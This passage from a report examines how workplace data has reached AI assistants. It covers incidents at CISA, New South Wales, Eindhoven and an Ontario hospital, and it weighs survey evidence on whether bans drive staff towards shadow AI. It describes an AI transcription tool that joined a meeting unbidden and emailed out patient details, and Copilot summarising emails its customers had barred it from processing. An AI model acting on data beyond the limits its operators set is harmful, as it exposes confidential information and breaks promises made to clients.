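- a file reaches a group only if everyone in the group may open it
- a tuned model never learned from a document that its user may not read
- an assistant without the right to delete files can't delete any.

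These guarantees don't cover what the model does with material it is allowed to use. It will probably leave the performance reports out of an answer about office addresses, and a good current model will probably refuse a payment above the limit. The odds can be anywhere from 63 to 99 percent depending on the model, and they are lower when the task is to write a helpful message rather than refuse a forbidden one. A firm can accept those odds for minor details such as a colleague's lunch preferences, but not for salaries or medical records.

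Software applies labels and confirmations consistently, but they are less reliable than they look because a person has to choose the right label or read the request before clicking.

An organisation can make some of the uncertain cases certain. If HR moves the performance reports into a separate file with its own access list, the retrieval check can protect them, and staff can still ask the assistant where the Leeds office is.

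## What went wrong in the documented incidents?

Sensitive data has reached the wrong AI assistants in four main ways. Some employers had no approved tool to offer, some employees ignored a rule, one agency head had an exception, and one approved assistant bypassed limits its customers had set. No one has shown that an outsider used the data to commit fraud, steal a secret or injure a person in any of the best-documented cases. The case that came closest to an injury involved a court report on a young child, and the danger came mainly from what the assistant wrote.

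### The acting head of CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, defends federal networks against hackers. In the summer of 2025 its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded contracting files to the public version of ChatGPT, according to Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026). The files were marked "for official use only", a label the government uses for sensitive but unclassified material.

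Politico's account comes from four anonymous officials in the department. CISA replied with a statement, which it also sent to Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk.

| | The anonymous officials | CISA's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Gottumukkala asked for it soon after arriving in May, while the department blocked ChatGPT for other staff | An authorised, temporary exception that some other employees also had |
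| Files | Contracting documents for official use only, none of them classified | No comment |
| Dates | Sensors flagged the uploads in August, several times in the first week | He last used ChatGPT in mid-July |
| Safeguards | Automatic security warnings | "DHS controls in place", not described |
| Aftermath | Senior officials reviewed the possible damage | No comment |

Both the officials and CISA had a stake in the story. Gottumukkala had tried to remove CISA's chief information officer the week before it came out, and at least six career staff had ended up on leave after a dispute over his polygraph test, so some officials may have wanted to damage him. CISA was defending its own boss. But CISA didn't deny the uploads in the quoted parts of its statement, and the officials named several people who had met Gottumukkala to discuss them, so the uploads probably happened. The dates are harder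 to settle, since a sensor could flag a July upload in August but would normally do so much sooner.

The sensors detected the uploads but didn't stop them. If several warnings came in one week, the first didn't prevent the next upload. GAO found that the department normally allowed only publicly available information in commercial tools. Gottumukkala's exception let him use ChatGPT, but unless it also lifted that limit, he wasn't allowed to upload these files.

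No harm has come to light, but Politico could not establish what the internal review concluded. Politico warns that OpenAI can use material entered into the public version to help answer other people's prompts. This could happen with these files only if OpenAI trained on them, and neither report gives the user's account settings.

On 5 February 2026 Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions to answer by 19 February. Grassley asked for a copy of every uploaded document and the full findings of the review, and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reports that on 27 February officials confirmed the department had moved Gottumukkala to a job at its headquarters. A senior official praised his work. The uploads may have contributed to the move, but nothing shows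 that they caused it, and Axios also describes wider doubts about whether he was qualified to run the agency.

The senator may never have received an answer. On 11 June, Grassley (2026) wrote to the new acting director about another leak and cited the February letter without mentioning a reply. A contractor's employee had reportedly kept CISA passwords and cloud keys in a public folder on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Some of the keys still worked for 48 hours after the folder went offline. CISA said it had no indication that the leak had compromised any sensitive data. No AI assistant was involved, but this leak was probably more dangerous because anyone on the internet could have copied the keys, while the contracting files went to one company.

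### Source code, flood victims and a Dutch city

Most of the other known uploads came from ordinary staff who had no special permission. In the most famous case, an upload of sensitive source code led to Samsung's 2023 ban, according to Canale and Soulis, who cite it as proof that the risk "is not hypothetical". The case does prove that exposures happen, and the ban shows how worried Samsung was, but Canale and Soulis mention no sign that a competitor obtained the code.

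Samsung's ban came afterwards, so the employees can't have been breaking it. The company surely had general rules about trade secrets, but a programmer trying to fix a bug may not think of pasting code into a chatbot as giving it to another company.

The New South Wales case is much better documented. In March 2025 a temporary worker at the state's Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, a tool the authority had not approved. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows about applicants to a programme under which the state buys, rebuilds or raises flood-prone homes. According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, it contained personal information on 2,031 people, including addresses, dates of birth and some health details. It held no bank details, passport numbers or tax file numbers.

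The applicants waited almost seven months to learn of the breach. The state disclosed it on 6 October 2025 in *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* (2025), a statement from the responsible minister, Janelle Saffin, that announced an expert review. That day was a public holiday, as iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* notes. The first estimate was that up to 3,000 people were affected, and forensic analysts later reduced it to 2,031.

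The authority has found no evidence that a third party gained access to the data or that any of it is publicly available online, and it considers the risk of misuse low. It still had to pay for an investigation. It also apologised for the distress to people who had already been through a flood, offered them counselling, and told them to watch for scams.

In its account, the authority doesn't explain how it discovered the upload. An independent review recommended clearer policies and decision-making and more regular checks of data security. The authority now blocks uploads of personal information to AI tools and limits manual downloads from core systems such as its grants software. The limit on downloads may matter more, because a worker who can't export 12,000 rows can't upload them anywhere. The authority also issued guidance on unapproved AI platforms after the breach, so it isn't clear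 whether the worker had been specifically told not to use them.

In an analysis of a 30-day sample, the Dutch city of Eindhoven found that staff had uploaded many files with personal data about residents and employees to public AI websites. The city reported this to the national data protection authority on 23 October 2025, according to Lintermans in *Privacy and LLMs*. Eindhoven then blocked public assistants, left staff with Microsoft's Copilot, and asked OpenAI to delete the files.

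Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience, not malice, and describes their scope and impact as unclear. A 30-day sample can't resolve this because it doesn't count uploads from earlier months.

In a smaller Dutch case, an employee of a medical practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot contrary to agreements, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*. At a telecoms company, an employee entered a file that included customers' addresses. The law firm's account gives no evidence of later misuse in either case.

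### The child protection report

In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court, which needed it to decide whether a young child required protection from parents facing charges over sexual offences. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) found that the worker had entered names and details of the risk assessment.

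The report listed the "age-appropriate toys" the parents provided as a point in their favour. One of these toys was a doll that the father had reportedly used for sexual purposes, a fact that should have alarmed the court.

About a week after the report went to court, a legal officer preparing for a further hearing noticed that its analysis and language were odd. The mistake did not change the department's or the court's decisions. The regulator could not identify an injury, but this is the only one of these cases in which an assistant's output could have directly caused one.

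The department had no rule on when staff could use such tools, did not train staff on them, and did not block them. It argued that its general technology and privacy policies were a sufficient control. The regulator reasonably disagreed, because staff could hardly learn from a general privacy course how a chatbot handles what they type or how often it gets things wrong.

The department then reviewed a year's cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with signs that somebody might have used ChatGPT. These signs are weak evidence, since an odd phrase doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote it, let alone that the worker typed in a child's name. Across the department, nearly 900 employees, almost 13 percent of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, but the department could not tell what they had entered.

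The regulator ordered the department to block 15 named tools, from ChatGPT to Grammarly, for child protection staff until 5 November 2026. The order restricted access by role, since it did not cover the department's other employees. It also barred child protection staff from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many governments approve for sensitive data. An approved assistant would have kept the family's details away from an outside company's consumer service, but it could have made the same mistake about the doll.

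### A meeting with an uninvited note-taker

On 23 September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met online to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined the meeting and recorded it. The tool belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) traces the breach to two lapses. A physician had used his personal email address for a meeting group, against hospital policy. After he left the hospital, the organiser did not remove that address from the invitation, so the meeting stayed in his private calendar for more than a year. He then installed Otter.ai on his own device, and the tool used the meeting link to join.

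Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the tool can join a meeting, transcribe it and send out the result without its user doing anything. Unlike with an upload, nobody decided to give these patients' data to an assistant, so a warning about what to type would not have helped.

The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients. The hospital learned of the recording because the tool emailed a summary, with access to the transcript, to the people on the invitation. Of the 65 people on the list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

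The hospital asked the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the data, but he didn't respond. The commissioner's office told the hospital it should have asked the company directly. By the date of the letter, 13 months after the meeting, the hospital had no confirmation that Otter.ai had deleted anything. The letter doesn't report any harm to the patients, two of whom had died by the time the hospital sent notices.

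The hospital blocked AI scribes on its own premises, but that would probably not have kept out a tool that joined from outside through a valid link. The commissioner's office recommended an audit of what happens when staff leave, and a virtual lobby where the host admits each participant by hand. Either could have prevented the recording. The lobby would also keep out tools that aren't on a block list, as long as the host checks the names.

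### Copilot and the confidential emails

In the Copilot case, staff used an approved assistant as their employers intended. Microsoft lets customers set a rule that stops Copilot from processing emails labelled confidential. In early 2026, a code error made Copilot Chat summarise such emails anyway if they were in the user's Sent or Drafts folders.

The bug did not affect inboxes, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that Copilot could presumably read entire threads in those two folders. A sent reply often contains the message it answers, so the bug may also have exposed other people's messages to Copilot.

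Customers reported the problem on 21 January 2026, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, and the fault had been active for some time before Microsoft acknowledged it. The article is by a customer who hadn't noticed that their organisation was affected. Users who get a helpful summary of a confidential draft have no obvious reason to suspect a fault, particularly if they wrote the draft.

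Briefly's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* quotes Microsoft's defence that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls this true but beside the point, because customers had barred the assistant, not the user, from processing the emails.

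The fault apparently didn't show anyone a colleague's email, which would have been much more serious, but it was still an exposure. A firm might have had a good reason for the rule, such as a promise to a client that no AI would process the client's documents. The fault would have broken that promise even if nobody else read them.

England's National Health Service seems to have been among those affected. According to the news portal GMX, it told the BBC that any summarised emails stayed with the people who had written them and that the fault had not exposed patient information. Microsoft has since deployed a fix. No report of the fault identifies any damage from it.

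### Which failures could tiers have prevented?

Most of these incidents had more than one cause, so the table gives the main one. The last column assumes that staff would not have bypassed the control, for example by using a private phone.

| Case | Main failure | Could tiering have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | An exception granted | Yes, if the exception had kept the limit on data |
| Samsung | Probably no approved tool | Probably, with an approved assistant for code |
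| New South Wales | A rule ignored, or never explained | Yes, with limits on downloads or uploads |
| Eindhoven | No effective limit on public tools | Mostly, with the block it adopted later |
| Dutch medical practice | A rule ignored | Only if software had enforced the rule |
| Victoria | No approved tool and no specific rule | The disclosure, but not the error about the doll |
| Ontario | A rule ignored, and access left open | Yes, by ending access when the role ended |
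| Copilot | An approved tool broke its limits | No, because the tiering itself failed |

CISA had more of the necessary controls than any of the others, including a default block, sensors and an official process for exceptions. Its sensors could evidently detect these uploads, so software might have been able to hold them until somebody checked the files. That would have let the director try ChatGPT on published documents.

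Written rules did little by themselves. The medical practice had a rule about patient data and the Ontario hospital had one about email addresses, but people broke both. In Ontario, nobody seems to have noticed until the transcript arrived. The controls most likely to have worked in these cases were ordinary ones that predate chatbots, such as removing people from invitations when they leave and restricting who can export a whole table.

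The Copilot fault needs a different remedy, since the customers had already done what Microsoft told them to. Firms could keep their most sensitive correspondence in a system that the assistant can't reach, so that a single code error would not be enough to expose it. Testing would also help. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* describes a test with an email about an invented project, in which Copilot acknowledged that the email existed but refused to disclose its contents. A firm that passes such a test in December can fail it in January after an update, so it has to keep repeating the test and include the Sent and Drafts folders.

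Moving staff from public tools to an approved one, as Eindhoven did, therefore doesn't remove the risk. The city then depends on one supplier's code instead of many separate decisions by employees. A fault in that code can affect everyone at once, but the arrangement is probably still better for a city because the supplier is under contract and can fix the fault for everyone at once.

### The incidents nobody records

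These cases are a poor guide to how often data leaks, or to which organisations leak the most. An incident becomes public only if somebody detects it and then reports it. If an organisation has $N$ exposures, detects a share $d$ of them and reports a share $r$ of those it detects, the public sees

$$R = N \times d \times r.$$

Suppose a careful organisation has 40 exposures in a year, detects half and reports half of those. It reports 10. A careless one has 200, detects 2 percent and also reports half. It reports two. The careful organisation has a fifth as many exposures but looks five times worse. (The numbers are invented, but a gap of this size in detection isn't far-fetched if only one of the two has any monitoring.)

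Detection in the real cases was partly luck. CISA had sensors and Eindhoven ran an analysis, but the Ontario hospital found out because the tool emailed its summary to dozens of people. If the tool had sent it only to its owner, the hospital might still not know. In Victoria, the mistake was strange enough for a lawyer to notice. A fluent and accurate report would have disclosed the same family's details to the same company, with no sign of it in the text.

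Organisations without monitoring can know much less about what their staff are doing than they think. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies of unapproved technology at work, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate its extent. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) reported that 55 percent of Dutch municipal employees used AI tools at work, without formal guidelines or support. Eindhoven is probably not the only Dutch city where somebody has uploaded a resident's file, but it is one of the few that checked and announced the result.

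*Misbruik van persoonsgegevens door gemeenteambtenaren* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), the Dutch data protection authority's study of municipal staff who misused personal data, found that municipalities did not always treat the misuse they discovered as a data breach or report it. In those cases, the victims received no warning. The study isn't about AI, but a municipality that doesn't disclose that an official looked up a neighbour would probably be no more willing to disclose that an official pasted the neighbour's file into a chatbot. The authority urges municipalities to share their experiences even where this could damage their reputations.

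The law also affects which cases become public. Privacy laws often require organisations to report leaks of personal data, which helps explain why so many known cases involve the data of patients, residents and flood victims. A firm that leaks its own trade secrets usually has no comparable duty to tell the public, and has good commercial reasons not to. Samsung's case is unusual because it became public, and the lack of similar reports since 2023 is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare.

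Armed forces have even more reason not to disclose leaks, and no leak through a military AI assistant appears to be public. The closest official record is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), which covers staff who did official business on messaging systems that the Pentagon doesn't control. Its pages carry SECRET markings, and the public version is redacted. If the Pentagon treats a review of messaging apps this way, it is unlikely to publish the details of a secret typed into a chatbot.

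## Do restrictions push staff towards unmonitored tools?

Bans on AI assistants probably push some staff towards tools that their employer can't see. But the best comparison available, from Denmark, suggests that bans prevent more people from using AI than they push into using it secretly. Approved assistants seem to draw many people away from personal accounts, although many staff who have one also use a personal account.

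The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian government agencies that restrictive policies "drive significant shadow usage outside organisational oversight". It lists this among "current operational realities" but gives no evidence for it. The claim helps to justify the agency's advice to let staff use public assistants by default.

*Shadow AI* is any use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. *Displacement* occurs when a restriction causes staff to switch from the restricted tool to an unapproved one. A firm can have a lot of shadow AI and no displacement if its staff would have used the same unapproved tools even without the restriction.

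### What would prove it

A ban can create shadow AI without changing anyone's behaviour. If a firm bans ChatGPT and 50 employees keep using it as before, the firm has 50 new shadow users, even though none of them has switched to another tool or device. The worry behind the Australian claim is that people will switch to a private phone or laptop, where the employer can neither see what they type nor warn them about it.

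A researcher would need to know which AI tools the same staff used before and after a restriction, on both work and private devices, to measure whether it pushed them towards unmonitored tools. The researcher would also need a comparison group with no new restriction, because AI use has been growing almost everywhere.

Suppose two invented firms each have 1,000 staff. The first bans public assistants and blocks them on its network, while the second changes nothing. The table shows how many people at each firm use a public assistant for work. (To keep the sums simple, nobody uses one in both places.)

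| Where they use it | Ban: before | Ban: after | No ban: before | No ban: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work computer | 400 | 50 | 400 | 480 |
| Private device | 100 | 220 | 100 | 160 |

At the firm with the ban, 120 more people use a private device than before. But the number also rose by 60 at the firm without one, so the estimate of displacement is

$$(220 - 100) - (160 - 100) = 60.$$

An estimate based only on the first firm would have been twice as large. The ban also left 430 fewer people using a public assistant on work computers than expected from the second firm's growth. About 14 percent of them used one on private devices instead, and the rest stopped or never started.

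The second row is hard to fill in because the employer's software can't monitor private phones, and staff who are breaking a rule have a reason to lie about it. No published study appears to have filled it in for an employer's ban, so the answer has to come from weaker evidence.

### What the surveys count

Surveys leave little doubt that shadow AI is common. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58 percent of employees regularly used AI for work. Seventy percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer, so at least 12 percent used both. Forty-four percent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing when they used it.

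Neither of the last two figures measures how many people restrictions pushed towards unmonitored tools. Staff can also break a policy while using an approved assistant, for example by pasting in a client's name. And some people hide their use of AI for reasons unrelated to any rule, such as not wanting their manager to think the job is easy. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study of 31,000 people, which Canale and Soulis also cite, 52 percent of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

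Hospitals are a good place to look for displacement, because their rules are strict and their staff are busy. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells AI tools for healthcare, commissioned an online survey of 518 American health professionals in December 2025, half of them care providers and half administrators. The company announced that "nearly 20 percent" had used an unauthorised AI tool. The exact figure was 17 percent, or about 88 people, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. The 57 percent in that headline is the sum of the 17 percent and another 40 percent who had come across such a tool at work, which is correct only if the two groups don't overlap.

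Half of the respondents gave faster workflow as a reason for using unauthorised tools. Those who provided care also mentioned curiosity and better functions. People want to work faster whether or not their hospital has banned anything, so this answer doesn't show whether restrictions pushed them towards these tools. The published results also don't separate hospitals that banned AI tools from hospitals that had never provided one. A doctor at the second kind of hospital may use ChatGPT because nothing else is available, and lifting restrictions there would authorise that use without changing what the doctor does.

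Small changes in wording can also change a finding. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes the annual breach report from Verizon, the telecoms company, as finding that 45 percent of employees regularly use AI on work devices, "authorized or not". Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the 45 percent as users of *unapproved* AI. If the report's wording is right, some unknown part of that 45 percent was using tools that the employer had provided.

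### Personal accounts on the office network

Netskope analysed its customers' traffic from October 2024 to October 2025, so its figures don't depend on what people are willing to admit. Over that period, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 percent, and the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25 to 62 percent.

The number of people using AI apps in the average organisation tripled over the same year, so this may be less of a success for approved assistants than it looks. The table shows an organisation that went from 100 AI users to 300.

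| Account | Share at start | People at start | Share at end | People at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 78% | 78 | 47% | 141 |
| Managed | 25% | 25 | 62% | 186 |
| Both (also counted above) | 4% | 4 | 9% | 27 |

The share of users on personal accounts fell by two-fifths, but the total number of users tripled, so the number on personal accounts rose by about 80 percent. This estimate is rough because Netskope's averages may not all describe the same typical organisation. However, the number on personal accounts would have fallen only if the total had grown by a factor of less than 1.66, which is well below the threefold rise.

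The effect of the managed accounts is less clear. If everyone would have started using AI anyway, and the share of users on personal accounts had stayed the same, 234 people would be on personal accounts, so the managed accounts kept 93 people off them. But some of the 200 new users may have tried AI only because their employer gave them an account. In that case, the managed accounts did more to add AI users than to move people off personal accounts.

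Netskope sees the growth in people who use both managed and personal accounts as a sign that approved tools still lack the convenience or features that staff want. That may be true, but the growth is weak evidence for it, because the share of managed-account users who also used a personal account hardly changed. It was 16 percent (4 of every 25) at the start and about 15 percent (9 of every 62) at the end. The group grew because many more people had managed accounts.

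Other surveys find that far more employees use personal AI tools for work. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries early in the year. Among employees with access to an enterprise AI tool, 88 percent also used personal ones for work, according to Dynamic Business' *Turns out employees do not trust the AI tools their companies picked*. In a separate Gartner (2026) survey of 574 Australians, the figure was 86 percent.

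A gap between 15 and 88 percent is too large to attribute to sampling. Part of it must arise because Netskope's software records only traffic that passes through an employer's systems, while a survey can also capture use on personal phones. Someone who asked a personal chatbot a single work question in March might also answer yes to a survey but never appear in the traffic data. But if private devices account for most of the gap, network data is a very poor guide to displacement, because displaced use moves to places the software doesn't monitor.

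The personal share may not have kept falling. Data Privacy and Security Insider quotes Verizon's 2026 report as finding that 67 percent of users reached AI services from work devices through non-corporate accounts. Verizon's sample differs from Netskope's, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the trend reversed. It does suggest that personal accounts may be less common among Netskope's customers, who have all bought software to control such use, than in most organisations.

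### Does blocking work on the network?

Netskope is more positive about blocking than the Australian agency, concluding that it has "generally been very effective". The number of generative AI apps it tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600 over the period, but the average organisation went from using six to only eight. In the top 1 percent of organisations, which Netskope says have laxer controls, the number rose from 47 to 89.

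The company sells the blocking software, and its figures could have an explanation less favourable to that product. Most people need only one or two assistants, so they would not use five times as many if the number on the market grew fivefold. Organisations that use 89 AI apps probably differ from the rest in more than their blocking rules. They may employ many programmers, or people whose job is to try new software.

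The most frequently blocked apps are easy to give up. ZeroGPT, which 45 percent of organisations block, checks whether a text came from an AI, and DeepSeek, which 43 percent block, is one chatbot among many. An employee who finds DeepSeek blocked can switch to ChatGPT, which may well be an approved tool. In that case, the block has moved the employee to a monitored tool, which is a good result for the firm. Blocking every assistant leaves no such option, so the success of selective blocking shows little about the effects of a general ban.

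### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT was close to a natural experiment on the effects of restricting access. The country's data protection authority suddenly blocked the service over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and it returned about four weeks later. Neighbouring countries had no ban, so researchers could use them as a comparison group.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub. The chance that an Italian programmer would publish a software release fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. The fall appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

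The economists also looked for signs of evasion. They used trends in the rest of the European Union to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Virtual private networks (VPNs) can make a connection appear to come from another country. On the first working day, Google searches about them were 52 points higher than expected on a scale from 0 to 100, but the effect faded over the next three days. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, was about 9 percent higher than expected over the week, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed.

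The output result did not appear in the version of the paper that replaced the first. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and found no clear change in overall output. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced programmers resolved fewer of the bugs and requests on their lists. One possible reason for the beginners' improvement is that ChatGPT had been giving them code with faults they couldn't recognise.

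The jump in circumvention remains in the later version, and it matters more for displacement than the coding figures do. Within one working day of the restriction taking effect, many more people than usual were looking for a way around it. This is the only evidence here that combines a sudden ban with a comparison group, and it supports the Australian claim.

The Italian search data only partly supports the idea that restrictions push staff towards unmonitored tools, though. People who searched for a VPN did not necessarily use one. The economists think the searches faded because people had gained access, but people who gave up would also have stopped searching. The figures also cover all internet users in Italy, including students, not just employees.

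A national ban also differs from an employer's rule in ways that could make evasion more or less likely. Italians who wanted to obey the ban could still use other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, so they had less need to evade it than staff whose employer blocks every AI tool. An employer's block is also much easier to evade, because staff need only a phone with a mobile connection, not a VPN. However, an employer can dismiss people, as Samsung warned its staff in 2023, whereas the Italian authority was investigating OpenAI, not its users.

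Assistants are also far more capable than they were in the spring of 2023, so a ban now takes away something more valuable. If losing ChatGPT made some beginners more productive then, they had little reason to look for it again. Few people would say the same of losing today's assistants, so staff are presumably more tempted to evade a ban.

### What people do when their employer says no

The largest study of employers' own rules is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). It surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark at the end of 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, such as accounting, law and teaching. About 43 percent had employers who encouraged them to use chatbots, 21 percent had permission, and 6 percent were explicitly banned from using them.

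Under a ban, the share of workers who had used a chatbot for work was roughly one-third of the baseline rate. If that baseline is close to the 47 percent reported for workers without encouragement, about 16 percent of workers under bans had used one anyway. For each of them, about two others who might otherwise have used one had apparently stopped or never started.

Some workers under a ban would have lied about using chatbots. But lying could explain the whole difference only if about two in three hidden users denied their use, in a survey sent through Statistics Denmark and not through their employers. Many people who hide AI use from colleagues are evidently willing to tell a researcher, since the global study counted them. The 16 percent may also include workers who used a chatbot only before the ban began, which would make the figure too high.

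A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the bans weren't random. Employers may ban chatbots where staff have little use for them, and people who dislike AI may prefer to work for employers that ban chatbots. The economists reduced this problem by comparing similar workers within the same occupation. They also found that a firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explained almost none of the difference between firms that encouraged chatbots and firms that didn't. Even so, the survey compares different people at one moment rather than following the same people before and after a rule change.

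The study also doesn't show where the 16 percent used their chatbots. Some may have used them openly on a work computer because the employer never enforced the ban. So 16 percent is closer to an upper limit on displacement to unmonitored tools than to an estimate of it. That is still a lot of people, and the employer doesn't know about most of them.

A much smaller study gives a better idea of who they might be. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight had worked under a total ban on generative AI, and five of them said they had used it secretly. Three participants described doing so on a personal laptop and keeping it off their work devices, which is displacement in the strict sense.

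These people had unusually strong reasons to use an assistant. Much programming software works badly with a screen reader, a program that reads the display aloud. An assistant could describe a diagram or summarise a long error log, so they didn't have to keep asking sighted colleagues for help. One participant described the choice as using it in secret or accepting that they would be slower. Five out of eight is far too small a sample to estimate a rate for anyone else, but the interviews show how a ban can be hardest on the people with the fewest alternatives. Some people do comply, including one participant who held off until their employer relaxed its rules but found it a struggle.

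Managers also seem to think restrictions displace AI use. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Several had avoided strict blocking because they feared it would move AI use to personal devices, where they couldn't see it or talk to staff about it. One pointed out that a person can always photograph the screen.

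But these were reasons for not imposing a ban, so they are predictions about what a ban would have done. The one operator that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early and thoroughly. The blocking may have worked, or it may have pushed their use onto phones without the managers knowing. Another manager in the study doubted such reports, saying that anyone who denied having shadow AI was "probably dreaming".

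### The Pentagon's messaging apps

The US military has had this problem for longer, with messaging apps rather than AI. With narrow exceptions, the Pentagon bars staff from handling non-public information on messaging systems it doesn't control, and senior leaders repeatedly issued reminders about information security between 2016 and 2023. In December 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed seven of its earlier reports and found that staff had not consistently followed the policy.

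One of those reports covers the start of the pandemic, when the department suddenly sent large numbers of people home. Some of them used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops because parts of the department weren't ready for so much remote work. The department had been warning staff about this for years, so a new restriction can't explain the change. Staff now needed to hold meetings from home and had no approved way to do it.

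This suggests that the effect of a ban depends on what else is available. Staff lose little from a ban on one app if an approved app does the same job, but otherwise they have to choose between following the rule and getting their work done.

Staff used outside apps partly for convenience, but some used them because they looked secure, and a better official app wouldn't necessarily change their minds. The inspector general recommended official tools that are easy to use, support group conversations and can be used with foreign partners. The department's technology office replied that it already had strong tools but conceded that they didn't fully meet commanders' need to exchange unclassified messages with allies.

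Nobody knows how many people use outside messaging apps for official business. The inspector general asked for a department-wide assessment, but the intelligence office agreed only to something smaller.

### Does an approved assistant bring people back?

Common sense suggests that restrictions push staff towards unmonitored tools, and most of the managers in the Australian study suggested the same. One of them told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that people use shadow AI less when they have "a common tool". Several operators waited until they had an approved assistant before restricting public ones, so that staff always had one to use. The fall in the personal share in Netskope's data is also consistent with the managers' view.

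None of this isolates the effect of the new tool, because staff at a firm that buys an assistant usually also get training, a new policy and perhaps a new network block in the same few months. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an experiment that avoids this problem by offering Microsoft Copilot to workers at random. Take-up depended heavily on the firm people worked for. A similar experiment could measure whether offering an approved assistant reduces the use of public ones if it also recorded each person's use of public assistants before and after the offer.

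A firm with an approved assistant may not have fewer people on personal accounts than a firm with a ban. In Denmark, 83 percent of workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use had used them. A firm of 100 people that matched that rate and gave every user an approved assistant would be giving it to 83 people.

| Situation | Share of users who also use personal tools | People using personal tools |
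|---|---|---|
| Ban, as in Denmark | All of them, at most | 16 |
| Approved assistant, Netskope's rate | 15% | 12 |
| Approved assistant, Gartner's rate | 88% | 73 |

Whether the approved assistant leaves fewer people using personal tools than the ban does depends on the source. The number is slightly lower with the assistant on Netskope's figures, but more than four times as high on Gartner's. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the sources measure different things in different countries.

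Counting the people who use unapproved tools also doesn't measure how sensitive their prompts are. Someone with an approved assistant can use it for a customer contract and ask a personal chatbot for help with the wording of a speech. Under a ban, anyone who wants an assistant's help with the contract has to put it into an unapproved tool. An approved assistant could therefore reduce the amount of sensitive data outside the firm's control even if the number of people with personal accounts stayed the same. That seems likely in most firms, but none of these surveys records which data went into which tool.

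An employer that provides an approved assistant also has to make sure it works for the people who are supposed to use it. One blind programmer's employer had built its own version of ChatGPT, but it was inaccessible, so the programmer couldn't use it. Managers at the Australian operators reported that staff kept going back to public tools when the approved one lacked a function or couldn't handle their data.

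### Why some of it stays

Even a good approved assistant usually arrives after staff have started using other tools. At several of the Australian operators, staff were already using ChatGPT when the policy came out, and they kept using it. Some operators work to budgets or regulatory plans that run for four or five years, during which consumer assistants improve many times over. Staff who pay for their own subscription while they wait have little reason to switch, because they already have saved chats and familiar settings.

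Much of the remaining use may not involve a decision to break a rule. *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on an analysis of 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions by the security company Harmonic Security. People used personal accounts for work 64.5 percent of the time, and 45.6 percent of their personal activity took place on plans that their employer paid for. The company concluded that people do the same kinds of task in whichever assistant is open. Someone who plans a holiday in the firm's account and drafts a client email in their own isn't trying to get around a restriction. A reminder or an automatic login would probably help them more than a change in the rules.

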